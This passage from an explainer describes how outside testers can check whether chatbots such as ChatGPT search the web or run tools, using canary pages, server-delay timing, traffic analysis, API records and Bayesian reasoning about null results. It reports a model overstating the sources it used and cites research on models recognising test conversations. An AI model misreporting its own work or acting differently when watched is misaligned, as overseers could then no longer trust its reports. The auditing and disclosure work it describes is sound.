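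SerpApi argues in *Reddit's lawsuit is a dangerous attempt to expand platform power* that it accessed public information and that Reddit never alleged SerpApi had accessed Reddit's own platform. Reddit (2026) replied in court that the defendants "do not even attempt to deny" getting around the protections. The lack of a denial is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at that stage a court has to accept the facts in the complaint as true, so defendants have good reason to argue about the law instead.

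MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case go ahead at the end of July 2026. The surviving claims include the central one, that SerpApi and Perplexity bypassed SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated visitors out of its results. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge found it plausible that Perplexity itself had bypassed SearchGuard, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries. He dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, and one of its claims against SerpApi.

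The ruling therefore does not establish that the test worked as Reddit describes. By early December 2026, the judge had also allowed a similar claim against Oxylabs to proceed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Perplexity had raised a First Amendment defence, and the case was going ahead without AWMProxy, which Reddit had not been able to find. The court had not yet ruled whether the test post proves Reddit's claim.

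Seiden and colleagues' results support the first half of Reddit's argument. Perplexity also returned text that had gone to Google's crawler in their study, and their method is public, so other researchers can repeat it. The study provides no evidence about SerpApi or how anyone got past SearchGuard.

### Does ChatGPT draw on Google?

Several people have used invented words and new pages to test whether ChatGPT relies on Google's search results. *ChatGPT Is Scraping Google*, a blog post from the search-marketing company On-Page.ai, presents three of these tests as proof that it does.

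In the first, the former Google engineer Abhishek Iyer made up the word "myshkalapatnaik" and put it on a page with a definition. No other page linked to it, and he submitted it only to Google. Once Google had indexed the page, he asked ChatGPT Plus what the word meant, and ChatGPT gave his definition.

ChatGPT is very unlikely to have guessed this definition, so the test shows that it obtained text from the page. The page was on a public website, where any crawler that had the address could read it, so it did not exist only "in one place: Google's index", as the post claims. Bing can also find a page that its owner never submitted. Willison, for example, discovered that Cloudflare had reported his new pages to search engines without his realising it. The server log could have shown whether Bing's or OpenAI's crawler had visited the page, but the post does not mention a log.

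In the second test, the search consultant Aleyda Solís published a new page and immediately asked ChatGPT about it with web search switched on. ChatGPT replied that the address was "not publicly indexed or possibly outdated", although Gemini could fetch the page live. She asked ChatGPT again after Google had indexed the page, and its answer matched the snippet in Google's results word for word.

The change in ChatGPT's answer fits with ChatGPT using Google, but other search engines could have found the page in the same period. The matching snippet is better evidence, provided that Google chose the wording itself. Many snippets repeat a description that the page's author wrote, which any search engine could display. ChatGPT also described its source as "a cached snippet via web search", but this is a self-report and does not name Google.

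ACME.BOT ran the third test, also using a page visible only in Google's index, and got the same result. The post does not explain how ACME.BOT ruled out other crawlers.

Besides these tests, the post cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI used SerpApi to get Google results for subjects such as news, sport and financial markets. It also cites a study by the marketing company Semrush, which found that the share of ChatGPT answers citing Reddit fell from about 60% to about 10% between early August and mid-September 2025. The post links this fall to Google removing an option for requesting 100 results at once. That may be right, but the fall took several weeks, and OpenAI could have changed how it ranks sources in that time.

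In contrast, Seiden and colleagues found no sign that ChatGPT used Google's results. Their sites were in Google's index, and six chatbots from other companies returned tokens that the sites had given to Google's crawler. ChatGPT returned only tokens given to OpenAI's own crawler. ChatGPT may use Google's results only when OpenAI's index lacks a page. Iyer's and Solís's pages were new, whereas OpenAI's crawler had had two months to find Seiden and colleagues' sites. OpenAI may also have changed its sources between the tests. The product tested may matter too, since Seiden and colleagues used a company's API wherever it offered web search, while Iyer used a paid ChatGPT account.

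A tester could check the first explanation by combining the two methods. The page would show different definitions of an invented word to Google's crawler, Bing's crawler, OpenAI's crawler and everyone else, after checking each crawler's IP address. The tester would ask ChatGPT about the word every day, starting when the page went online. If ChatGPT gave Google's definition at first and switched to OpenAI's after OAI-SearchBot had visited, that would be strong evidence that ChatGPT falls back on Google for pages missing from its own index.

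## Response times and the data sent to the user's device

A chatbot that looks something up before it answers has to wait for the result, so using a tool can slow its answer. Many other things can also slow an answer, and a tester who only measures response times can rarely tell which was the cause. Timing is much more useful when the tester introduces the delay.

### Why a slow answer proves little

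The time between sending a message and receiving the full answer is roughly a sum:

T = T_wait + T_read + T_write + T_tools + noise

T_wait is the time the message spends in a queue when the provider's servers are busy. T_read is the time the model takes to process the prompt. T_write is the time it takes to generate text, including any reasoning that the user doesn't see. T_tools is the time the tools take to run, and noise covers everything else, such as network delays. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses a similar sum for AI agents. For each tool, it multiplies the delay per call by the number of calls.

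The user can measure only T. To infer that a tool ran, they would have to rule out the other parts of T, which are often larger. *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, with reply limits from 48 to 1,536 tokens (words or parts of words), and 30 calls to two public web services that stood in for tools. The median was 4.23 seconds for a model call and 0.97 seconds for a tool call. A somewhat longer reply can therefore add as much time as a tool call.

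Tools don't have a typical delay either. On a web-browsing benchmark in *SPORK* (2026), the median tool delay was 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% of calls took 70 seconds or more. *TraceLab* (2026) found that 70% of the tool calls Claude made as a coding agent finished within a second, while 4.9% took over a minute. So a fast answer doesn't rule out tool use. Even agents that rely on tools may spend most of their time on other things. Tools took 16% to 37% of the total time in *SPORK*'s three workloads, and 13% to 48% in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026).

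A change of settings can affect response time more than a tool call does. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, ChatGPT-interpreted* compares two settings for how much search material an OpenAI model receives. Across three runs, the high setting added 1.6 to 3.5 seconds. In ChatGPT, a setting may change without the user knowing. According to Suganthan Mohanadasan, a search-marketing researcher who logs changes in the data ChatGPT sends to his browser, the default option picks the model automatically and can switch to a slower reasoning model for a single answer.

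### Delaying your own server

The tester can avoid most of these problems by controlling the delay. They set up a canary URL on a server that waits a chosen number of seconds before sending the page. They ask the chatbot about the page, sometimes with the delay and sometimes without it. If the model needs the page before it can answer, the answer should be delayed too. Busy servers and long reasoning will still affect individual trials, but they should affect both groups about equally if the tester randomises the order.

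Suppose, as an illustration, that the tester runs 20 trials with no delay and 20 with a five-second delay, and that response times in each group have a standard deviation of three seconds. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = 3 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.95 seconds

A difference of five seconds is then about 5.3 standard errors. If the response times roughly follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100,000 experiments.

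Passive timing would do far worse with the same number of trials. A tool that adds one second would shift the average by only about one standard error, and the tester would need 500 trials in each group to reach 5.3 standard errors. Even that result would show only that one kind of question takes longer than another, which could be because the model writes longer answers to it.

The five-second result has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 seconds. It shows that the answer depends on the page, but is too imprecise to show that the whole delay was added to the response time. To test that, the tester can try several delays, such as 0, 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and plot the response time against them. A slope of 1 means that the product waits for the page once before answering, and a slope of 0 means that it doesn't wait. A slope of 2 suggests that it requests the page twice in sequence. A slope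 of 0.5 could mean that it fetches the page in only half the trials, which the tester can check in the server log. If the line flattens at long delays, the page reader probably times out.

Each trial needs a new web address. *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), a study by the search consultancy RESONEO, found that ChatGPT reuses its copy of a page for about 30 minutes. In one test, two unconnected paid accounts in different countries requested the same page 22 minutes apart. The second account received the random text that the server had generated for the first, and the server recorded no second visit. A tester who used one address for all 40 trials would probably see the delay only in the first.

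It also helps to ask for a one-word answer, which shortens T_write, and to fix the model and reasoning level where the product allows it. A few very slow answers can distort an average, so the tester should compare medians too.

### What the delay adds to the server log

A server log shows whether something requested the page, but a delayed answer is evidence that the product waited for the page. This helps distinguish a live fetch from a link preview, which may not delay the answer. It also helps identify answers based on an old copy of the page. According to RESONEO, when ChatGPT's copy is more than about 30 minutes old, ChatGPT answers from that copy and fetches a new one in the background for the next request. The log then shows a visit at the right time, although the answer contains the old text. Delaying the server's response should not affect such an answer.

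The response time may also stay the same because the product fetched the page while doing something slower, which would hide the delay. This is probably uncommon for agents that work in steps. *SPORK* reports that only 15% to 25% of tool calls in two benchmarks could run in parallel with the call before them.

The same approach works for a code interpreter, even one with no internet connection. The tester asks the chatbot to run a program that pauses for either 0 or 20 seconds and then prints a word. A model without an interpreter can write the word, but its answers are unlikely to take 20 seconds longer whenever the program contains the longer pause. The tester should read any code the product displays, because the model may shorten or remove the pause.

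### A timing audit of 17 providers

The best published example of a controlled timing test concerns prompt caching, in which a provider stores some of its work on a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins the same way. This shortens T_read. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests for caching in the APIs of 17 providers, run in September and October 2024.

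Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times for prompts whose beginnings they had just sent, and 250 for new prompts made of random letters. They took the measurements in random order and limited each reply to one token, so that the time spent writing it, T_write, hardly mattered. They then compared the two sets of times with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions and doesn't assume a bell curve. They counted a result only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. For most tests of this kind, the maximum cost was between $1.69 and $8.44.

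Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At 7, different customers shared a cache, so one customer could in principle find out whether another had recently sent a particular prompt. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, users shared a cache only within their own organisation, as both companies' public documentation had stated. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the problem, so the audit no longer describes current products.

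DeepSeek's API reported how many tokens came from the cache, so the researchers knew that caching was working, but they found no significant difference in response times. If they had relied on timing alone, they would have missed a feature that DeepSeek openly offered.

### What encrypted traffic shows

Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its size or arrival time, and a tool call can change this pattern. For example, a large burst of data after a pause may be a finished image.

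Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can recognise such patterns in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. They used scripts to run 50 popular custom GPTs in a browser and recorded the encrypted traffic from 7,311 conversations. They divided each recording into 1,800 time slices and counted the packets and bytes going each way. In their examples, a web search produced one burst of traffic during retrieval and another during the summary, while plain conversation produced a fairly even flow.

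They then trained a neural network to sort the recordings into five behaviours: calling an outside service, analysing a document, making an image, sending the user to another site, and writing plain text. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the network's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The paper reports an F1 of 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix. Both are high, but the test was easier than an outsider's task in some respects. Zhang and colleagues left out web browsing because it often occurred together with other behaviours, and discarded text-only conversations with fewer than 500 characters. The recordings also included traffic from other websites that the browser opened, which would have made some behaviours easier to recognise.

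A classifier of this kind can choose only among the behaviours in its training data. To train one for a new product, the tester needs recordings in which they already know whether a tool ran. The classifier is therefore better suited to monitoring a known tool than to discovering an unknown one.

Other traffic studies show how much information these patterns contain, but they don't identify tools. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones. They scored each classifier by its area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% if the classifier finds every target question with no false alarms. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, according to the paper's table. (The text gives 98%, but at least four of those 17 scored lower.) Classifiers that used timing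 alone averaged only about 70%, so most of the information was in the packet sizes.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used 60,000 interactions to identify which of ten models had written a response, with 97.7% balanced accuracy. But they ran the models on their own server and limited the classifier to those ten. A company may change a commercial product's model, hardware or way of grouping text at any time. Since McDonald and Bar Or's warning, OpenAI and Microsoft have also added random padding to their responses to disguise the sizes. In a test on one model, this lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%.

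All three papers treat traffic analysis as an attack, because an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi could use it to spy on customers. A tester should record only their own sessions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that even then, the method needs a trained model for each agent and provider and gives only a probable answer.

Traffic is much more informative if the agent runs on the tester's computer, as ChatGPT Work can. When a tool runs on the provider's servers, the user's connection carries only the conversation. A local agent contacts websites directly, and *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) explains that the names of those sites remain visible in address lookups and in the opening messages of encrypted connections. On Windows, the monitoring software Sysmon can record which program made each lookup, so the tester can separate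 the agent's activity from that of other programs.

### Tool-call records in APIs

Testers using their own session seldom need to guess the contents of the traffic from packet sizes, because their browser or program decrypts it. The decrypted data sometimes includes a record of the tool calls.

When a model uses web search in OpenAI's Responses API, the response includes an item called `web_search_call`. This item lists an action, which can be searching, opening a page or finding text within a page. According to OpenAI's web search guide, the entry for a search "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. The customer can also request a list of the sources consulted. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API also offers search models, but it returns only the answer and its citations, so the customer can't see whether a search took place.

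When Claude runs code that processes search results, customers of Anthropic's API can use a documented setting to omit both the search calls and their results from the response. A researcher who receives logs from another company's application should therefore ask how that company configured this setting. A long task may also pause before it finishes, in which case the first response contains only part of the record.

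A result can appear in the record without the model having read it. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude writes code that filters the results, and only the code's output reaches the model. A canary token could therefore appear in the search results but never enter the model's input.

RESONEO describes two other features of OpenAI's API that help testers, and credits both to Jérôme Salomon of the search-software company Oncrawl. Setting `external_web_access` to false tells the model to answer without accessing the web, so any page text it returns must come from a stored copy. Another option adds the age of OpenAI's copy to each search result, in a line such as "Crawled: 6 days ago". RESONEO found no documentation for this line and warns that OpenAI could remove it.

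### Comparing the model's account with the record

Researchers can use a record of a model's searches to check the model's own descriptions of them, which are often wrong. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* compares two groups of tests. In the first, gpt-4o-mini-search-preview described its own searches through the Chat Completions API. In the second, GPT-4o answered through the Responses API, and a script counted the searches and sources in the record.

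In one run the first model claimed to have used "10 sources" but cited only one. In another it claimed "12 distinct sources" but cited only a YouTube video. The project's conclusion that the model overstates its sources may be true, but a citation count leaves out any source the model read and didn't cite. When GPT-4o searched successfully, its record nearly always listed 12 sources, so the claim of 12 may have been correct. The records can't confirm this, because they came from a different model in different conversations.

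Counting citations is a poor way to count searches. When asked for an unchanging fact, the first model stated in all three runs that it had answered from memory, but in one run it cited Britannica. It also gave accurate live Bitcoin prices without a citation in two of three runs, so it must have received data that it did not cite.

A better test would compare a model's account of its searches with the record of them in the same response. The tester would ask a model in the Responses API to answer a question and then state how many searches it ran, what it searched for and which pages it opened. After a few dozen questions, the tester would know how often the model reports a search it didn't run and how often it leaves out one it did.

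Records can also show problems that aren't visible in the answer. In the March 2026 tests of GPT-4o, the model added old dates to its search queries, one of which was "latest developments in EU AI regulation 2023". A user who saw only the answer would know that the chatbot had searched, but not that it had searched for the wrong year.

### The search labels in ChatGPT's web app

Web chatbots also send structured data, which the browser turns into the visible page. RESONEO used a browser extension to record this data for 1,249 ChatGPT answers that drew on the web, mostly in July 2026. The answers came from free and paid accounts in several countries. Instant mode was used for 682 of them and thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, for 567.

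In 760 of the answers, each search result had a field named `result_source`, which gave the result's source as labrador, bright, oxylabs or serp. The other 489 answers had no such field. RESONEO last saw the field on 21 July, and on 22 July it was missing from every answer.

Because the names alone don't identify the suppliers, RESONEO ran ChatGPT's queries on Google and Bing and looked for the pages ChatGPT had received. About one in three of the "bright" pages appeared on Google's first page of results, compared with one in 20 on Bing's. When a page appeared on Google, its title matched Google's version character for character nine times out of ten, including where Google had cut it short. This is strong evidence that "bright" supplied Google results. RESONEO concludes that "labrador" is OpenAI's own index, because its results matched neither search engine.

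Before the field disappeared, the shares for ordinary search results were as follows.

| Account and mode | Answers | labrador | bright | serp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, instant | 158 | 63.6% | 34.7% | 1.6% |
| Paid, thinking | 176 | 23.6% | 74.6% | 1.9% |

In instant mode, ChatGPT drew almost entirely on labrador for questions about stable facts, but about equally on labrador and Google for questions about live events. This may explain why Seiden and colleagues traced ChatGPT's text only to OpenAI's own crawler, while others' tests with new pages pointed to Google. The source apparently depends on the mode and the question, and RESONEO found that a third of its repeated prompts switched sources.

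After 22 July, RESONEO had to infer the source from the format of each result. While the labels still existed, 99.9% of results with a text extract longer than 195 characters came from labrador. A long extract is therefore a good sign of labrador, but the figure doesn't show how often short extracts also come from there. A later breakdown of thinking mode credits labrador with no more than 3% of results for any kind of question, and Google with at least 95%. In the labelled data, labrador's share was 23.6%. RESONEO attributes differences between its averages to the mix of questions, but that wouldn't explain a gap that appears for every kind of question. Either ChatGPT's sources changed or the new method undercounts labrador.

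### What the browser data leaves out

RESONEO found 759 pages that the model had opened and read, about 1.2% of all pages listed as sources. The model opened nearly all of them in thinking mode on paid accounts. The true number may be higher, because the data doesn't show pages that the model opens and then discards. Since July, opened pages have been visible only through the citations that refer to them.

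In instant mode, 85% of ChatGPT's citations linked to addresses that were not in the search results, compared with 31% in thinking mode. Some came from maps and product cards, which have their own links. RESONEO suspects that the model wrote many of the others from memory. A link under an answer is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT retrieved the page.

A tester also cannot use the API's record to fill gaps in the web app's data. Reuters was the most common news site in RESONEO's recordings of the app, with 120 appearances, but it never appeared in ten API calls designed to find its articles. The data can also differ between accounts on the same app. In June, Salomon found a fifth label, "bing", on 93.7% of the sources in a Team account, while RESONEO never saw that label in its own accounts.

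### Who controls the record

A tool-call record is better evidence than the model's own account because ordinary software usually writes it when the call happens. But the provider writes that software and decides which fields to send. OpenAI removed the `result_source` field without losing any feature users could see. RESONEO notes that the removal came two days after a court dismissed Google's complaint against SerpApi, but has no evidence that the two events are connected.

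Mohanadasan's log shows how quickly such data can change. In early August, OpenAI renamed the field that held ChatGPT's search queries from `search_model_queries` to `search_queries`. By 20 August that field was gone too, and the queries appeared inside the text of the tool call, in lines such as `fast|Zendesk AI agents pricing 2026|30|zendesk.com`. Ordinary search answers had also moved to a connection that the browser opens when the page loads, which makes them harder to record. These observations come from one account, but one capture is enough to show that a format exists.

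A monitoring program that looked for the old field would have found no queries after the change, and its owner might have concluded that ChatGPT had stopped searching. Testers can guard against this mistake by regularly asking a question that always triggers a search. If the program finds no queries for that question, the fault is probably in the program.

Testers can also check the product's record against their own server log, which the provider doesn't control. They ask the product to open 20 new canary URLs, each in its own conversation, and count how many of the requests in the log also appear in the record. Any missing request shows that the record is incomplete. If all 20 appear, the record probably omits fewer than 14% of such requests (at 95% confidence), though this result applies only to live page fetches and could change with the next update.

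## What a null result shows and how to combine tests

A null result shows only that certain requests, on certain accounts and dates, produced no visible sign of a tool. Seiden and colleagues got no tokens from four chatbots, including DeepSeek, but DeepSeek opened a secret page when Search Engine World's testers pasted in the page's address.

A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, because a product without the tool almost never passes the test. Suppose a test reveals a working tool 30% of the time, and a product without the tool passes by luck once in a million attempts. One success multiplies the odds that the tool exists by 300,000, while one failure reduces them by only 30%, because a product with the tool would also fail 70% of the time. For practical purposes, a single success proves that the product had the tool in that conversation, provided that control trials have ruled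 out other explanations.

### How much ten failures count

If each test would reveal an existing tool with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is

P(all n tests miss | tool exists) = (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. The chance that the product has the tool also depends on how likely that seemed before the tests. If π is this prior probability, Bayes' rule gives

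P(tool exists | n misses) = π(1 − p)^n / [π(1 − p)^n + (1 − π)]

After the ten failures, a tester who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the model could use the tool would lower that estimate to about 2.7%. A tester who started at 90%, perhaps because the provider's documentation lists the tool, would still be at 20%.

The result depends heavily on p.

| Chance that one test reveals the tool | Chance that ten tests all miss it | Probability of the tool after ten misses, from a prior of one half | Tests needed to bring the chance of missing it below 1% |
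|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.9% | 37% | 90 |
| 30% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 13 |
| 80% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 3 |

Testers can estimate p by running the same test on a product known to have the tool. If they have no such product, they can calculate how high p could be given that they never saw the tool. At 95% confidence, ten misses rule out only a tool that would show up in more than about 26% of such tests.

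If the tests differ, the tester multiplies their chances of missing the tool. Suppose a pasted web address would reveal web access 90% of the time, a search question 50% and a program that makes a network request 30%. All three would miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 3.5%, which is nearly as low as for ten repetitions of the weakest test. Different tests are also less likely than repeats of one test to fail for the same reason, and multiplying the chances assumes that the tests fail independently.

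### When more tests don't help

Companies often give a tool to only some users. When Willison wrote about ChatGPT Work, only paying subscribers could use it. A company may also limit a tool to one country, or try it on a random share of accounts without telling anyone. Repeating a test on an account that lacks the tool will never reveal it.

Let q be the probability that the tester's account has the tool, given that some accounts do. The chance of missing it is then

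P(all n tests miss | some accounts have the tool) = (1 − q) + q(1 − p)^n

With q = 0.5, p = 0.3 and n = 10, the chance of missing the tool is about 51%, compared with 2.8% under the simple formula. A tester who began with a 50% probability that the tool exists would still put it at 34% after ten null results. No number of further tests on the same account could bring the chance of missing the tool below 50%, but ten tests on each of five randomly chosen accounts would bring it down to 3.6%. Five accounts that one person opened on the same afternoon are not a random sample, because they share a country, an account age and probably a subscription.

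Timing causes the same problem. A company can add a tool the day after a test, or switch one off for a week because of a fault. Fifty trials in one hour provide good evidence about that hour, but ten trials on each of five days would be more likely to detect a tool that is available only some of the time.

Some tools respond only to certain requests. Willison's test of `container.download` succeeded with an address that ChatGPT had already viewed and failed with one that ChatGPT had assembled itself. The chance of success with assembled addresses was apparently zero, so a hundred attempts would have revealed no more than a single attempt. After a few identical failures, changing the request is better than repeating it.

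Refusals need to be counted separately from misses, because a refused request doesn't test the tool. If a chatbot refuses six requests out of ten, only four have tested it. Suppose p = 0.3, measured on a product that never refused, and a tester starts with a 50% probability that the tool is available. Four misses lower that probability to 19%, whereas counting the six refusals as misses too would wrongly lower it to 2.7%. The wording of a request affects how often the chatbot refuses. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) infers that new US state laws give AI developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests that look like security work. "Summarise this page" is therefore a better test than "probe your sandbox for network access".

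Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models could distinguish test conversations from real ones well above chance. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on whether such awareness changes behaviour as mixed.

### An audit of a fictional assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant called Marlow and states on its help page, "Marlow cannot access the internet." The statement could mean that Marlow can't open a page the user names, that it can't search the web, that code it runs can't reach the internet, or that none of the company's software opens web pages for the user. The tester writes these down as four separate claims and saves a dated copy of the help page. To avoid the temptation to stop as soon as the results look right, the tester also decides in advance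 how many trials to run and what will count as a success.

The tester has one free and one paid account, both in Germany, and switches memory off in each. For comparison, they use another chatbot that they know can search and read pages. They publish pages about an invented painter in early September because search engines may take weeks to index them. The other tests run from 9 to 22 November 2026, starting with those that take the least effort.

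| Test of Marlow | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether it can access the web, in ten new conversations | Ask about an invented tool too | It denies having either, every time |
| Paste in a new canary URL, ten times per account | Do the same with the other chatbot; also paste ten addresses without sending the message | Marlow never gives the token, and the other chatbot gives it nine times; the log shows one request for every address pasted into Marlow, sent or unsent |
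| Ask for the latest lottery numbers after each of four draws, on both accounts | Ask the other chatbot | Marlow is never right, and the other chatbot always is |
| Ask about the invented painter, five times per account | Ask the other chatbot | Only the other chatbot returns tokens |
| Ask for the hash of a random string, three times per account | Ask a similar model through an API without tools | Only the paid account gets it right, all three times |
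| Have the paid account run a program that requests a canary URL, five times | Run the program on the tester's own computer | Only the tester's computer reaches the server |
| Have the paid account install a software package released that morning and hash one of its files, on three days | Ask for a version that doesn't exist | The hash is right all three times, and the false version produces an error |

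Marlow's denials change little, because self-reports are weak evidence. The denial of the invented tool shows only that Marlow doesn't agree to everything.

The canary URL result is the most confusing. The log shows requests even for addresses that the tester pasted into the chat window but never sent, so the chat window is probably generating link previews. Without those unsent addresses, the requests would have looked like evidence that Marlow reads pages. Some of the company's software does open web pages, which contradicts the broadest reading of the help page and may matter to someone who pastes in a private link, but there is no sign that the text of a page reaches the model.

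How unlikely is a page reader now? Suppose the tester began at 30%. The other chatbot gave the token nine times out of ten, so its true rate is probably at least 60%. If Marlow had a similar page reader on either account, ten trials on that account would all miss it only about once in 10,000 times. However, the tester also thinks that a page reader, if there is one, has a 20% chance of being limited to accounts they don't have, such as business accounts. That possibility now dominates the calculation:

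0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

More trials on the same two accounts would barely lower this figure. One trial on a colleague's business account would be more useful.

The lottery question covers a gap in the canary test, because a product might refuse unknown addresses but still search well-known sites. A draw of six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, so a model is very unlikely to guess the right one, and it can't have learned it from training data collected before the draw. The question about the painter adds a little more evidence that the model has no search tool, since a search engine had certainly indexed her pages by then.

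The last three tests concern code. The correct hashes show that the paid account can run programs. The five failed requests suggest that those programs can't contact an arbitrary website. But on three days the assistant hashed a file that had not existed the day before, so new material from the internet must be reaching the code environment. It might come directly from the public package library or from a copy that the company keeps up to date. The test doesn't distinguish between these two sources, or show whether code can send data out.

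The report should open with the package result, worded to match what happened: "In three of three attempts between 9 and 22 November 2026, on one paid account in Germany, Marlow installed software packages released the same day." The past tense matters because the company may change the product before anyone reads the sentence. "Marlow has internet access" would be too broad, because readers would think Marlow can browse.

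The null result needs more detail so that readers can judge how much was left unchecked: "In 20 attempts over the same period, on one free and one paid account in Germany, Marlow showed no sign of reading a web page from a pasted address. The same test succeeded in nine of ten attempts with a chatbot known to read pages. The test did not cover business accounts or other countries." Writing "Marlow cannot read web pages" would repeat the company's claim as if the tests had confirmed it.

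Before publishing, the tester should send both findings to the company. If the company replies that the help page referred only to browsing, a clearer help page would fix the problem. The tester should repeat the canary and package tests after each major update and add the new dates to the report.

### Is black-box testing enough?

The audit did not establish whether Marlow's business accounts have a page reader. An employee with the product's configuration files could probably find out in a few minutes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. It recommends white-box access, which covers a model's weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, deployment details and the company's test results.

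They argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. In the Marlow audit, the assumptions were the values of p and q. The tester had measured p on a different product and guessed q, and the final 8% depended mainly on the guess.

They also point out that an outsider can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot fails to return a token, the page reader may be missing, or a filter may have removed the page's text before the model received it. The choice of questions can also bias the results, and a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Similarly, a company that recognised an auditor's website could block its page reader from opening it, so testers should use a new, unannounced domain.

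Casper and colleagues give an example of what white-box access could add. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model doesn't adjust its answers to flatter a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for flattery in sample answers, while white-box access would also let them check whether the model's internal activity contains any trace of the user's politics. If no classifier could find one, that would be stronger evidence that the model can't flatter people in this way.

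For tool access, a model's weights would help much less, because the tools belong to the product. Someone with all of Claude Opus 4.6's weights would still have needed to read Czapla's software to know that it would run `read_secret`. The paper's case for outside-the-box access is therefore the part that applies best here, though the paper devotes more space to white-box methods.

Companies have resisted such access. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than accessing its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. They call this claim unsubstantiated. They answer the objection that auditors might leak secrets by saying that inspectors in other fields work on site under confidentiality rules. For example, the International Atomic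 Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited. Auditors can easily repeat their queries, and they don't need to know how the model works inside. The paper also asserts that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. This claim is too strong for products that differ between accounts and change from week to week, but the paper does identify a real weakness of documents and code, which may describe a version the company hasn't released or a setting it has since changed.

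Without inside access, Gu and colleagues found caches shared between customers, Willison found undocumented features in ChatGPT's code environment, and Search Engine World uncovered Copilot's disguised page requests. These findings all show that something exists or happens, which black-box tests do well. None of them shows that a product lacks a tool, and the argument of Casper and colleagues is hardest to answer on this point. The timing test by Gu and colleagues, for example, missed the caching that DeepSeek openly offered.

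### What testers are allowed to do

An outside tester is usually also a customer, and the provider can close the tester's account. In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that AI companies voluntarily commit not to take legal action against researchers or close their accounts over good-faith safety research that followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The paper also argued that companies should not be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

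Legal protection for researchers in the United States is still incomplete. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy also may not cover every kind of AI research, according to Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people for reporting security flaws. HackerOne responded in January 2026 with a voluntary safe harbor, described in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else does.

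This helps only with companies that join. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selects testers through an application process. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and asks researchers to notify the company before they publish. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot has a search tool may not be looking for a vulnerability, so it is unclear whether that definition covers this work.

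US copyright law is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it rejected one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed that reasoning as confirmation that the usual research techniques don't violate the section, but it doesn't help a researcher who has lost an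 account.

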